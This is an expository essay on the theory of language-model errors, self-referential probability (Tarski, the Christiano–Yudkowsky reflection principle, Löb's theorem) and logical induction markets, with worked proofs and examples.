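| Result | Infinitely many errors | Probability below any chosen ε, with high confidence |

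The two theorems do not conflict, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If we toss a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, but their total probability is less than one in a million. Similarly, a model can be wrong about all but finitely many prompts and still answer 99.9% of users correctly. But someone who looks for its mistakes will find them easily.

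*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the frequency of errors in a related problem, where a program receives strings from an unknown language and has to generate new ones. The program may make infinitely many errors, but only at a limited rate. The collections of languages it can handle form a strict hierarchy based on that limit, so permitting more frequent errors lets a program handle some collections that it otherwise couldn't.

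### The price of memorising

If prompts use an alphabet of 27 characters and 99.6% of them are at most 20 characters long, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires about 2 × 10³⁴ examples for their program to get both the error and the failure probability down to 1%. Without some limit on how common long prompts are, no fixed number of examples is enough. For any learner and any number of examples, there is a truth and a distribution for which the error is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/3. This is another no-free-lunch theorem, with worse constants because there are infinitely many possible answers.

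Suzuki and colleagues do not think real models need this much data. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm must be causing it, and the kind of argument Xu and colleagues use does not explain it. That seems right, but it does not make such errors easy to avoid. A program that only memorises is no use on a new prompt, and to do better a learner has to exploit regularities in language or in the facts.

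Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If someone's birthday is not in the training data, each date has about a 1/365 chance of being right. *Innovation* (2026) proves that under assumptions like this, a model produces false statements at a rate proportional to how often it goes beyond its data, so only a model that never says anything new avoids such errors entirely. For birthdays, the paper's bound implies that, with 95% confidence, at least 94% of the new statements are false.

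A model with too little memory can make errors even about facts in its training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study models that must distinguish patternless facts from plausible falsehoods. They prove that when memory is limited, the best strategy is to be confident about some falsehoods rather than to abstain or forget. The classical theory of compact lookup tables shows how much memory this can save. Storing a million facts exactly, out of 10¹⁵ plausible claims, takes about 31 bits per fact. If the table may accept 1% of the false claims, the minimum drops to about 6.6 bits, but that 1% is about 10¹³ claims, or ten million falsehoods for every fact.

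## Probability in place of a truth predicate

Xu and colleagues built a truth function to contradict a language model. A single sentence can similarly contradict a definition of truth. The *liar sentence* is "This sentence is not true". If it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski used this ancient puzzle to prove that a language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

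Arithmetic can describe sentences because we can number them. Let ⌜φ⌝ be the code number of the sentence φ. By a standard result called the diagonal lemma, for any property of numbers that the language can express, some sentence G is provably equivalent to the statement that ⌜G⌝ has that property. Now suppose a formula True(x) held of ⌜φ⌝ exactly when φ is true. Applying the lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence λ with

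$$\lambda \iff \text{not True}(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner).$$

By assumption, True(⌜λ⌝) holds exactly when λ is true. So λ is true exactly when it is not true, and no such formula can exist.

Tarski responded with a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below. Other logicians let sentences such as λ be neither true nor false. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed giving every sentence a probability instead. Their work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

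### The obstacle to exact self-knowledge

Let ℙ(φ) be the probability that an ideal reasoner gives to the sentence φ. We require ℙ to be coherent and to give probability 1 to every sentence that a background theory T proves. We also add a symbol P to the language, so that the reasoner can assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, such as P(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2. Sentences with P are claims about the values of ℙ, and the reasoner may be wrong about those values.

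Suppose the reasoner always knows whether its probability for a sentence is below 1/2. Let π be the sentence "my probability for π is below 1/2". If ℙ(π) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of π, which makes ℙ(π) equal to 1. If ℙ(π) is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain that π is false, which makes ℙ(π) equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory.

Campbell-Moore (2015) argues in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that banning sentences like π would also exclude ordinary statements, because self-reference can arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, announces, "I don't have high credence in anything that the next prime minister says today." If Smith wins, the statement refers to itself.

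### The reflection principle

Christiano and his co-authors require slightly less self-knowledge. Their *reflection principle* is that, for every sentence φ (including those that contain P) and all rational numbers a and b,

$$a<\mathbb P(\varphi)<b\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb P\bigl(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\bigr)=1.$$

If ℙ(φ) is 0.7, the reasoner is certain that ℙ(φ) is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

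Now let G be "my probability for G is below p", where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. If ℙ(G) were below p, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of G, so ℙ(G) would be 1. If ℙ(G) were above p, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so ℙ(G) would be 0. ℙ(G) must therefore equal p. In that case the principle requires the reasoner to be certain that its probability is as close to p as we like, but leaves open which side of p it falls on. For p = 0.3, Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes a reasoner who sees a 30% chance that its probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. The first figure must be 30% because G is the statement that this probability is under 0.3.

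If the principle included the endpoints of the interval, we could set both a and b to p. A reasoner with ℙ(G) = p would then have to be certain that the probability of G was exactly p. It would therefore be certain that G was false, so ℙ(G) would be 0 and the contradiction would return.

In the other direction, the principle also holds at the endpoints. If ℙ(φ) were below a, the reasoner would be certain of that. So if the reasoner gives positive probability to "my probability for φ is at least a", then ℙ(φ) is at least a.

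### Why such a reasoner exists

It is not obvious that any assignment of probabilities can satisfy this principle for all sentences at once. For G alone, with p = 0.3, suppose P refers to some other assignment ℙ′, whose values the reasoner knows to any desired precision but not exactly. The reasoner must give G probability 1 if ℙ′(G) is below 0.3 and probability 0 if it is above 0.3. If ℙ′(G) is exactly 0.3, the reasoner may give G any probability from 0 to 1, because the reasoner cannot tell whether the value is below 0.3.

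The permissible values form a step when plotted against ℙ′(G), with a vertical edge at 0.3. A reasoner who satisfies the principle corresponds to a point on this step where the two probabilities are equal. The diagonal line of equal probabilities crosses the vertical edge at a height of 0.3. With exact self-knowledge, only the value 0 would be permissible at 0.3, so the step would have no vertical edge and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

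*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the full proof, which does this for all sentences at once. We treat an assignment as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. The space of all such points is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give T probability 1. A is closed in this space and therefore compact, and it is convex because any weighted average of two assignments in A is also in A. If T is consistent, A is also nonempty, because T then has a model (a structure in which all its sentences hold) and we can give probability 1 to whatever holds in that model.

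For each ℙ′ in A, let f(ℙ′) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every correct statement about ℙ′ of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b. This set is convex. It is nonempty because T places no restrictions on the new symbol P, so we can interpret P as ℙ′ in a suitable model of T.

We also need f to have a *closed graph*, meaning that if assignments ℙ′ₙ converge to ℙ′, and members ℙₙ of f(ℙ′ₙ) converge to ℙ, then ℙ belongs to f(ℙ′). Suppose a < ℙ′(φ) < b. Then a < ℙ′ₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so these ℙₙ give the statement a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b probability 1, and so does their limit ℙ. This step would fail if the inequalities included their endpoints, because a sequence of numbers below a can converge to a.

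The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now guarantees that some ℙ belongs to f(ℙ). This ℙ gives probability 1 to every correct statement of the required form about itself, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

### Is it a loophole in Tarski's theorem?

The paper concludes, in a passage quoted in the *Walkthrough*, that Tarski's result is "in some sense an artifact of the infinite precision demanded" by complete certainty. This overstates the case, because P does not represent truth. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the usual axioms of arithmetic remain consistent if we add the false statement that they are inconsistent. The existence proof also applies to this enlarged theory, so a reasoner can satisfy the reflection principle perfectly and still be certain that arithmetic is inconsistent.

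If we also require the reasoner to be right about arithmetic, Tarski's theorem applies again. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) notes that no formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives probability 1 to arithmetical truths and 0 to falsehoods, since "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth. Christiano and his co-authors add a new symbol for ℙ rather than defining it in the original language, and they prove that the symbol can be given a suitable interpretation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement suspected that this introduced a second language without saying so.

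The reflection principle also holds in only one direction. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is below 1". If ℙ(H) were below 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain of H, which is a contradiction, so ℙ(H) must be 1. H is then false, even though it has probability 1. A two-way principle would require all such certainties to be correct, so it would be inconsistent. Christiano accepted this limitation, remarking that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

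The reasoner cannot even recognise that it satisfies the principle. In any model where P obeys the principle for all sentences and treats provably equivalent sentences alike, the same argument shows that P(⌜H⌝) = 1, so H is false. But ℙ(H) = 1, so the set of such models has probability 0. In the discussion of the announcement, Christiano confirmed that each instance of the principle gets probability 1 while the general statement gets probability 0.

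Another drawback is that the reasoner must be certain that one of its own probabilities is infinitesimal. Let Z be the sentence "my probability for Z is 0". If ℙ(Z) were above 1/n for some whole number n, the reasoner would be certain of that and so certain that Z is false, which would make ℙ(Z) equal to 0, a contradiction. Hence ℙ(Z) = 0. The reasoner is then certain that Z is false, meaning that its probability for Z is positive. It is also certain that this probability is below 1/n for each ordinary whole number n. Only a positive infinitesimal satisfies both conditions, so the models that ℙ relies on must contain *nonstandard* numbers, including whole numbers larger than every ordinary one.

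As a result, the reasoner is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) exceeds 1/n for some whole number n, but for each particular n it is certain that this is not so. This violates the *Gaifman condition*, which requires

$$\mathbb P(\exists x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb P\bigl(\varphi(0)\text{ or }\varphi(1)\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }\varphi(n)\bigr).$$

In this example the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the violation is as large as possible.

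Finally, the existence proof gives no way to compute ℙ, and none exists if T includes arithmetic. Suppose a program always gave a value above 1/2 to sentences that T proves and below 1/2 to sentences that T refutes. Consider the sentence "the program outputs at most 1/2 for this sentence". If the output is at most 1/2, T can prove the sentence by working through the program's run, so the output should have been above 1/2. If the output is above 1/2, T can refute the sentence in the same way, so the output should have been below 1/2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) still describes a computable reasoner whose probabilities for a sequence of sentences like G converge to p.

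### Löb's theorem

Christiano and his co-authors were looking for a reasoner that could trust itself. Martin Löb had proved that if a theory T strong enough for arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", it also proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, this means that a consistent T cannot prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Yudkowsky explained in his announcement why this matters for AI programs that rewrite themselves. If a program accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound, each successor apparently has to use a weaker theory than the program before it.

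The direct analogue of Löb's theorem for probabilities is false, as the sentence 0 = 1 shows. Since ℙ(0 = 1) is 0, the reasoner is certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 1/2. It is therefore certain of the conditional "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 1/2, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If the analogue held, the reasoner would have to be certain that 0 = 1, which contradicts ℙ(0 = 1) = 0. For any positive threshold, the reasoner can be certain that it gives contradictions a probability no higher than that threshold.

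Löb's proof uses a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then θ", where θ can be any claim, such as that Santa Claus exists. The blogger qmaurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, worked out where a probabilistic version breaks down. Let L be "if my probability for L is positive, then my probability for θ is 1", and suppose ℙ(L) is positive. By reflection, the reasoner is certain that ℙ(L) is positive. The reasoner therefore gives positive probability to L and its condition both being true, and so to "my probability for θ is 1". A claim of this form is true if the reasoner gives it positive probability, so ℙ(θ) is 1.

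We have just shown that the conditional in L is true. In Löb's proof, the theory can reproduce the corresponding argument, so it proves its version of L and then θ. Here the conditional means that either ℙ(L) is exactly 0 or ℙ(θ) is exactly 1, and the reflection principle gives no certainty about exact values. Therefore, if ℙ(θ) is below 1, ℙ(L) is 0 even though the conditional in L is true.

The lack of a Löb theorem also leaves the probabilities of some sentences undetermined. In ordinary logic, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. For the sentence "my probability for this sentence is above p", the reflection principle permits the values 0, p and 1 without favoring any of them.

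*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proposes a substitute. It conjectures that T proves x if T proves that x holds whenever the reasoner is confident that "if I am confident of x, then x". This could let programs cooperate when each is willing to do so once it is confident enough that the whole group will. The post leaves open whether the lemma's assumptions are consistent. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argued that the logic of Christiano and his co-authors satisfies them, but the argument treats probability 1 as interchangeable with provability. A commenter pointed out that H has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. That post's author has since called its framing "somewhat confused".

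### The button that nobody presses

The *procrastination paradox* shows how self-trust can go wrong. In one version, an infinite sequence of agents share the same ℙ, and each in turn may press a button that at least one of them needs to press. Each agent prefers to leave it to others, so it presses the button only if it assigns a probability below 90% to a later agent pressing it.

Let Bₙ be the statement that some agent after agent n presses, and suppose ℙ(Bₙ) is below 0.9. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, ℙ(Bₙ₊₁) is also below 0.9. By reflection, the agents are certain of this, so they are certain that agent n + 1 presses. But then ℙ(Bₙ) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. So every agent assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a later agent pressing, and by their rule no agent ever presses.

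If these probabilities are strictly above 90%, then for each particular agent, the agents are also certain that it will not press. This is another case of the Gaifman failure, and here it has practical consequences. The reflection principle keeps the agents' beliefs about their own probabilities accurate, but it does not prevent false confidence that something will eventually happen. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same flaw in a related model of mutually predicting agents.

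### Other theories of self-referential probability

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) start from laws of probability that the reasoner can use in its own proofs. One rule gives probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms, including statements about P. Their basic system is consistent, but adding either of two axioms about the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities makes it inconsistent. The first is that if φ has probability 1, then the statement "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The second, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had thought uncontroversial, is that the probability of φ, given that φ has probability a, should be a.

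They also tried adding the Gaifman condition. The resulting system is consistent but *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that for some property, it proves that each individual whole number lacks the property and also that some whole number has it. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and prefer the system without the condition.

Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker principle, that the statement "A, and the rational probability of A is 0" should have probability 0. When A is the sentence Z, which states that its own rational probability is 0, both halves of the statement are equivalent to Z. The principle then implies that Z has probability 0. This is what Z states, so we have proved Z, and a sentence we have proved should not have probability 0.

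The reasoner of Christiano and his co-authors satisfies Schechter's principle, because whenever ℙ(A) is positive, the reasoner is certain that it is positive. It avoids the contradiction by rejecting the last step. We can prove from outside that ℙ(Z) is 0, but the reasoner believes that ℙ(Z) is positive but infinitesimal, so it never accepts Z.

Hannes Leitgeb's 2012 theory follows the *revision theory* of truth. We start with a guess about which sentences are true, re-evaluate every sentence using that guess, and repeat. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb 2019) explains that "0 = 0" eventually stays true, while the liar sentence keeps switching. Since the liar sentence is true at every other stage, one could say that it is true half the time. This approach keeps classical logic and precise probabilities, but it produces an endless sequence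 of interpretations, with no obvious reason to regard any one as correct. Campbell-Moore notes that the final stage of Leitgeb's construction also badly violates the Gaifman condition.

Campbell-Moore's own theory builds on Saul Kripke's account of truth, in which we evaluate a sentence only after evaluating whatever it depends on. We can evaluate "0 = 0" first and then "the probability of 0 = 0 is 1", but we never reach π, because it depends on itself. Campbell-Moore gives such sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the range for π is the full interval from 0 to 1.

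This theory restates self-knowledge with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least a, then the reasoner is certain that it is. For π, neither "the probability is at least 1/2" nor its negation counts as true, so the requirement does not apply and no contradiction follows. The theory can also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition, but it gives no guidance on how confident to be in π.

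### Can incoherence be rational?

In 2013, Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion from sentences like π. If self-knowledge and coherence conflict, perhaps rational people should sometimes be incoherent. He argued that the usual accuracy and Dutch book arguments for coherence need revision when a sentence's truth depends on what someone believes, and that the revised arguments no longer require coherence.

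We can see why by calculating Brier scores for π and its negation. If a person's credence in π is below 1/2, π is true, and otherwise it is false. The last column gives the largest guaranteed loss for a bettor with these credences who trades at most one £1 ticket on each sentence with someone who knows the credences.

| Credence in π | Credence in not-π | π is | Brier score | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
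| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 | £1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 | £1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 | £0.50 |

The credences in the third row are incoherent, but they have the best possible Brier score and a smaller certain loss than any coherent pair. The nearest coherent credences are in the first row. Moving to them would improve the score to 0.125 if π stayed false, but the move makes π true. The earlier proof that coherent credences are more accurate assumed that changing one's credences does not change the facts.

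However, the credences in the third row model self-knowledge poorly. π is the statement that one's credence in π is below 1/2, and this person is certain that the statement is false but still gives π a probability of 1/2.

Campbell-Moore replies that coherence and self-knowledge don't conflict if we state self-knowledge with the truth predicate. This answers Caie's argument from introspection, but not the calculation in the table, which makes no assumption about introspection. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational person should suspend judgement about such sentences. But someone who suspends judgement about π has no credence in it, and so no credence below 1/2. On a plain reading, π is then false, and anyone who notices this has a reason to stop suspending judgement.

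## Logical induction: coherence reached over time

A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not calculated that digit would more sensibly give a credence of 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Uncertainty about what follows from things we already accept is called *logical uncertainty*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. With limited time, FairBot may fail to find a proof, and it has no way to act on a statement that is probably true but unproved.

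No program can meet the exact standard. We used the sentence "the program outputs at most 1/2 for this sentence" to show that no program always gives values above 1/2 to sentences arithmetic proves and below 1/2 to sentences it refutes. Logicians call these two sets of sentences *computably inseparable*.

A coherent assignment that is certain of every theorem gives theorems 1 and refutable sentences 0, so no program can compute one. Allowing errors smaller than 1/2 does not help, because the proof only needs theorems to get values above 1/2 and refutable sentences to get values below it. Every program is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 on some theorem or refutable sentence. Assigning 1/2 to every sentence requires no logic and is wrong by exactly 1/2 on each of them, so no program has a smaller worst-case error.

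*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves the exact result differently. If we could compute a coherent assignment, a program could go through all the sentences in order and accept each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of the accepted sentences above zero. The accepted sentences would form a consistent, complete theory that includes arithmetic. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can list such a theory.

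### Values that change over time

The obstacle is easier to avoid if the values can change. A program could start every sentence at 0, search through all proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof of it. Every theorem would eventually reach 1. But if arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, both the sentence and its negation would stay at 0, so the final values would not be coherent. In 2012, Abram Demski described a computable procedure whose values become coherent in the limit.

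Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement. Suppose a slow program will eventually output a single digit. A procedure could assign 100% probability to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a procedure that learns to avoid such conflicts long before it has the proofs. They see this as its main advantage over Demski's.

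### A market in sentences

Each day, the procedure sets a price between £0 and £1 for every sentence, and these prices are its credences. A share in a sentence is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover also outputs more theorems each day. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides, in time polynomial in n, how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price on day n. We value a trader's holdings under every labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader exploits the market, and a procedure that meets it is a *logical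 inductor*.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50p and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader's possible loss never exceeds £10. The trader then gains 50p a day forever, and so exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20p each and ten in B at 30p each, for £5 in total. Once the theorem prover publishes "A or B", these shares are worth at least £10 under every remaining labelling.

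De Finetti's standard bans every Dutch book at once, so a bettor can fail it just by not knowing a theorem that someone else knows. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker standard.

| | No Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Anyone, with any knowledge | Polynomial-time traders |
| What they must not achieve | Any certain gain | Unlimited gains with limited possible losses |
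| Period | Every moment | All days taken together |
| Can a program meet it for arithmetic? | No | Yes |

A trader may therefore win £1 million from a logical inductor's mistakes, as long as the winnings eventually stop.

### Why a price cannot oscillate forever

Suppose the price of some sentence falls below 40p and rises above 60p infinitely often. A trader who never holds more than one share could buy below 40p and sell above 60p, gaining at least 20p each time and never risking more than 40p.

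This strategy jumps from buying nothing to buying a whole share at 40p, but the criterion covers only strategies that vary continuously with the price. The trader can instead start buying at 45p and buy a larger fraction of a share as the price falls, up to a whole share at 40p. Selling works the same way between 55p and 60p. Each full cycle now earns at least 10p, so the gains grow without limit as the cycles repeat, while the trader is never more than 45p down. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price of every sentence must converge.

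Without the limit of one share, a trader could buy 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, and would still profit every time. But the possible losses would grow without bound, so the strategy would not count as exploiting the market.

Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95p, a trader could wait until the theorem prover published it and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5p on each. If A and B cannot both be true, and the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of the prices of A and B, a trader could keep buying shares in "A or B" and selling shares in A and B.

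### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program and prove that it meets the criterion. The program first lists all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. A trader that exceeds its limit on a given day makes no trade that day.

Some of these traders could lose unlimited amounts, so the algorithm makes copies of each one with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on. A copy makes the same trades as the original, but scales down any trade that could take its losses beyond its budget. The algorithm combines all the copies into a single firm, in which the copy of trader k with a budget of £b has weight 2^−(k+b). Trader k doesn't join until day k, which keeps each day's computation finite.

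The weighted budgets add up to £2. If one copy makes unlimited gains, the others can cost the firm at most £2, so the firm makes unlimited gains too. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

They can be found using a rule that raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, keeping all prices between £0 and £1. Since the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the firm buys only at £1 and sells only at £0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most £2⁻ⁿ on day n. The firm's total gain is then less than £1, so neither it nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

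If traders' orders could jump as prices change, there might be no suitable prices. For example, a trader who buys a share in the sentence "my price today is below 50p" when its price is below 50p, and sells one otherwise, profits at every price. If the trader's orders change gradually, there is some price at which they neither buy nor sell. The reflection principle avoids the same paradox by leaving the reasoner slightly uncertain of its own exact probabilities.

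### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic cannot prove this in general. For each n, "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because we can prove it by running the program, though the run might take far longer than n days. Even so, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches £1 as n grows.

The same is true of any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are. If the price kept dropping below 95p, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the proof, never holding shares in more than one unproved theorem at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

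A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n add up to nearly £1 on day n once n is large, even if nobody can yet tell which is true. If no feasible method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10p for those digits and stays close to 10p until the inductor has the resources to compute the digit.

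The calibration theorem guarantees that if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80p converges, it converges to about 80%. But the proportion may not converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50p is sensible throughout, but at least 90% of the sentences so far are true after each true block, and at most 10% are true after each false block. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to about the predicted level.

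If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and £1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50p, another at 25p, another at 12.5p, and so on. This would cost at most £1 in total, but the number of shares would grow without limit, and the theorem prover would never rule out that they are worth £1 each.

One such sentence states that arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function f, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than f(n), but it never becomes certain that no such proof of any length exists. It therefore violates the Gaifman condition, as Christiano and colleagues' reasoner does. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable procedure can both be coherent in the limit and always become certain of a generalisation as it sees all the instances.

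Logical inductors also develop accurate beliefs about their own prices. If the nth sentence in a sequence is "my price on day n is below 80p", its price on day n approaches 80p as n grows. The price gets so close to 80p that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their later prices. If a logical inductor conditions on its later price for a sentence being above 95p, its present credence in the sentence is at least about 95%. Sentences such as "my price for this sentence next year will be below 50p" are an exception. That sentence is false if next year's price is 50p or more, so the inductor learns to give it a credence near 0 on that condition. If the inductor conditions only on the price being extremely close to 50p, its credence is about 50%. The theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually as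 the later price passes the threshold, so that it never depends on the exact price.

### No date for good behaviour

None of these theorems gives a date by which the prices become reliable, and no program can supply one for every theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any tolerance and compute a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its price always stays within the tolerance of £1. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do, by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a day on which the price is too low for the sentence to be a theorem. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price settles below £1, so the second search succeeds.

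This argument applies to every logical inductor, however much computing power it uses, but it does not rule out useful bounds for particular kinds of sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between running time and speed of convergence, but they leave open how to quantify it.

The prices on any particular day can also be absurd. A logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, because finitely many bad days don't affect whether the criterion is met. For the same reason, no finite record of prices can show that a procedure fails the criterion. Even without tampering, a logical inductor might price "A and B" at 12p and B at 1p on day 17. The usual formula would then give A a probability of 1,200% given B, so the definition of conditional credence has to cap it at 100%.

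The algorithm is far too slow to use because it finds prices by trying combinations of fractions until one works. If the firm traded in only 20 sentences and the algorithm tried only whole numbers of pence, there would be about 10⁴⁰ combinations. It also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Garrabrant and colleagues regard it as a theoretical ideal that might inspire practical methods, and do not intend it for practical use.

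Finally, no program can compute the limiting prices, since they are coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1. We can only compute the daily prices, which approach them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* criticises all probabilities that can only be approached in this way, because we never learn how close the current value is to the limit. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they often know how quickly the error shrinks.

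This is a serious objection to using the limiting prices as a guide. It is weaker against the theorems about day n, which describe the prices the algorithm has computed by then. But those theorems do not specify how large n must be, so someone looking at today's prices still cannot tell whether to trust them.

### A bound that requires an oracle

Related work on predicting sequences obtains an explicit bound on errors by giving up computability. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has to predict the whole sequence, so the predictor can fail to learn a rule that covers only part of it. In an example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are chosen to disrupt the prediction. Solomonoff's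 predictor never fully learns the copying rule. At infinitely many even positions, the probability it gives the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

A trader in a logical induction market does not have to predict everything. It can bet that each even-numbered bit matches the one before it without predicting the odd-numbered bits, and it can correct an inconsistency between the prices of two sentences without interpreting either sentence.

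*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a modified Solomonoff predictor can also learn from such incomplete models, and bounds its expected total squared error in terms of the length of a description of the model. If that bound were 10, the expected number of predictions that are wrong by more than 0.1 would be at most 1,000, although they could come at any time. The predictor relies on a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. No program can replace this oracle, because another program could then use the replacement to predict its own output and output the opposite.
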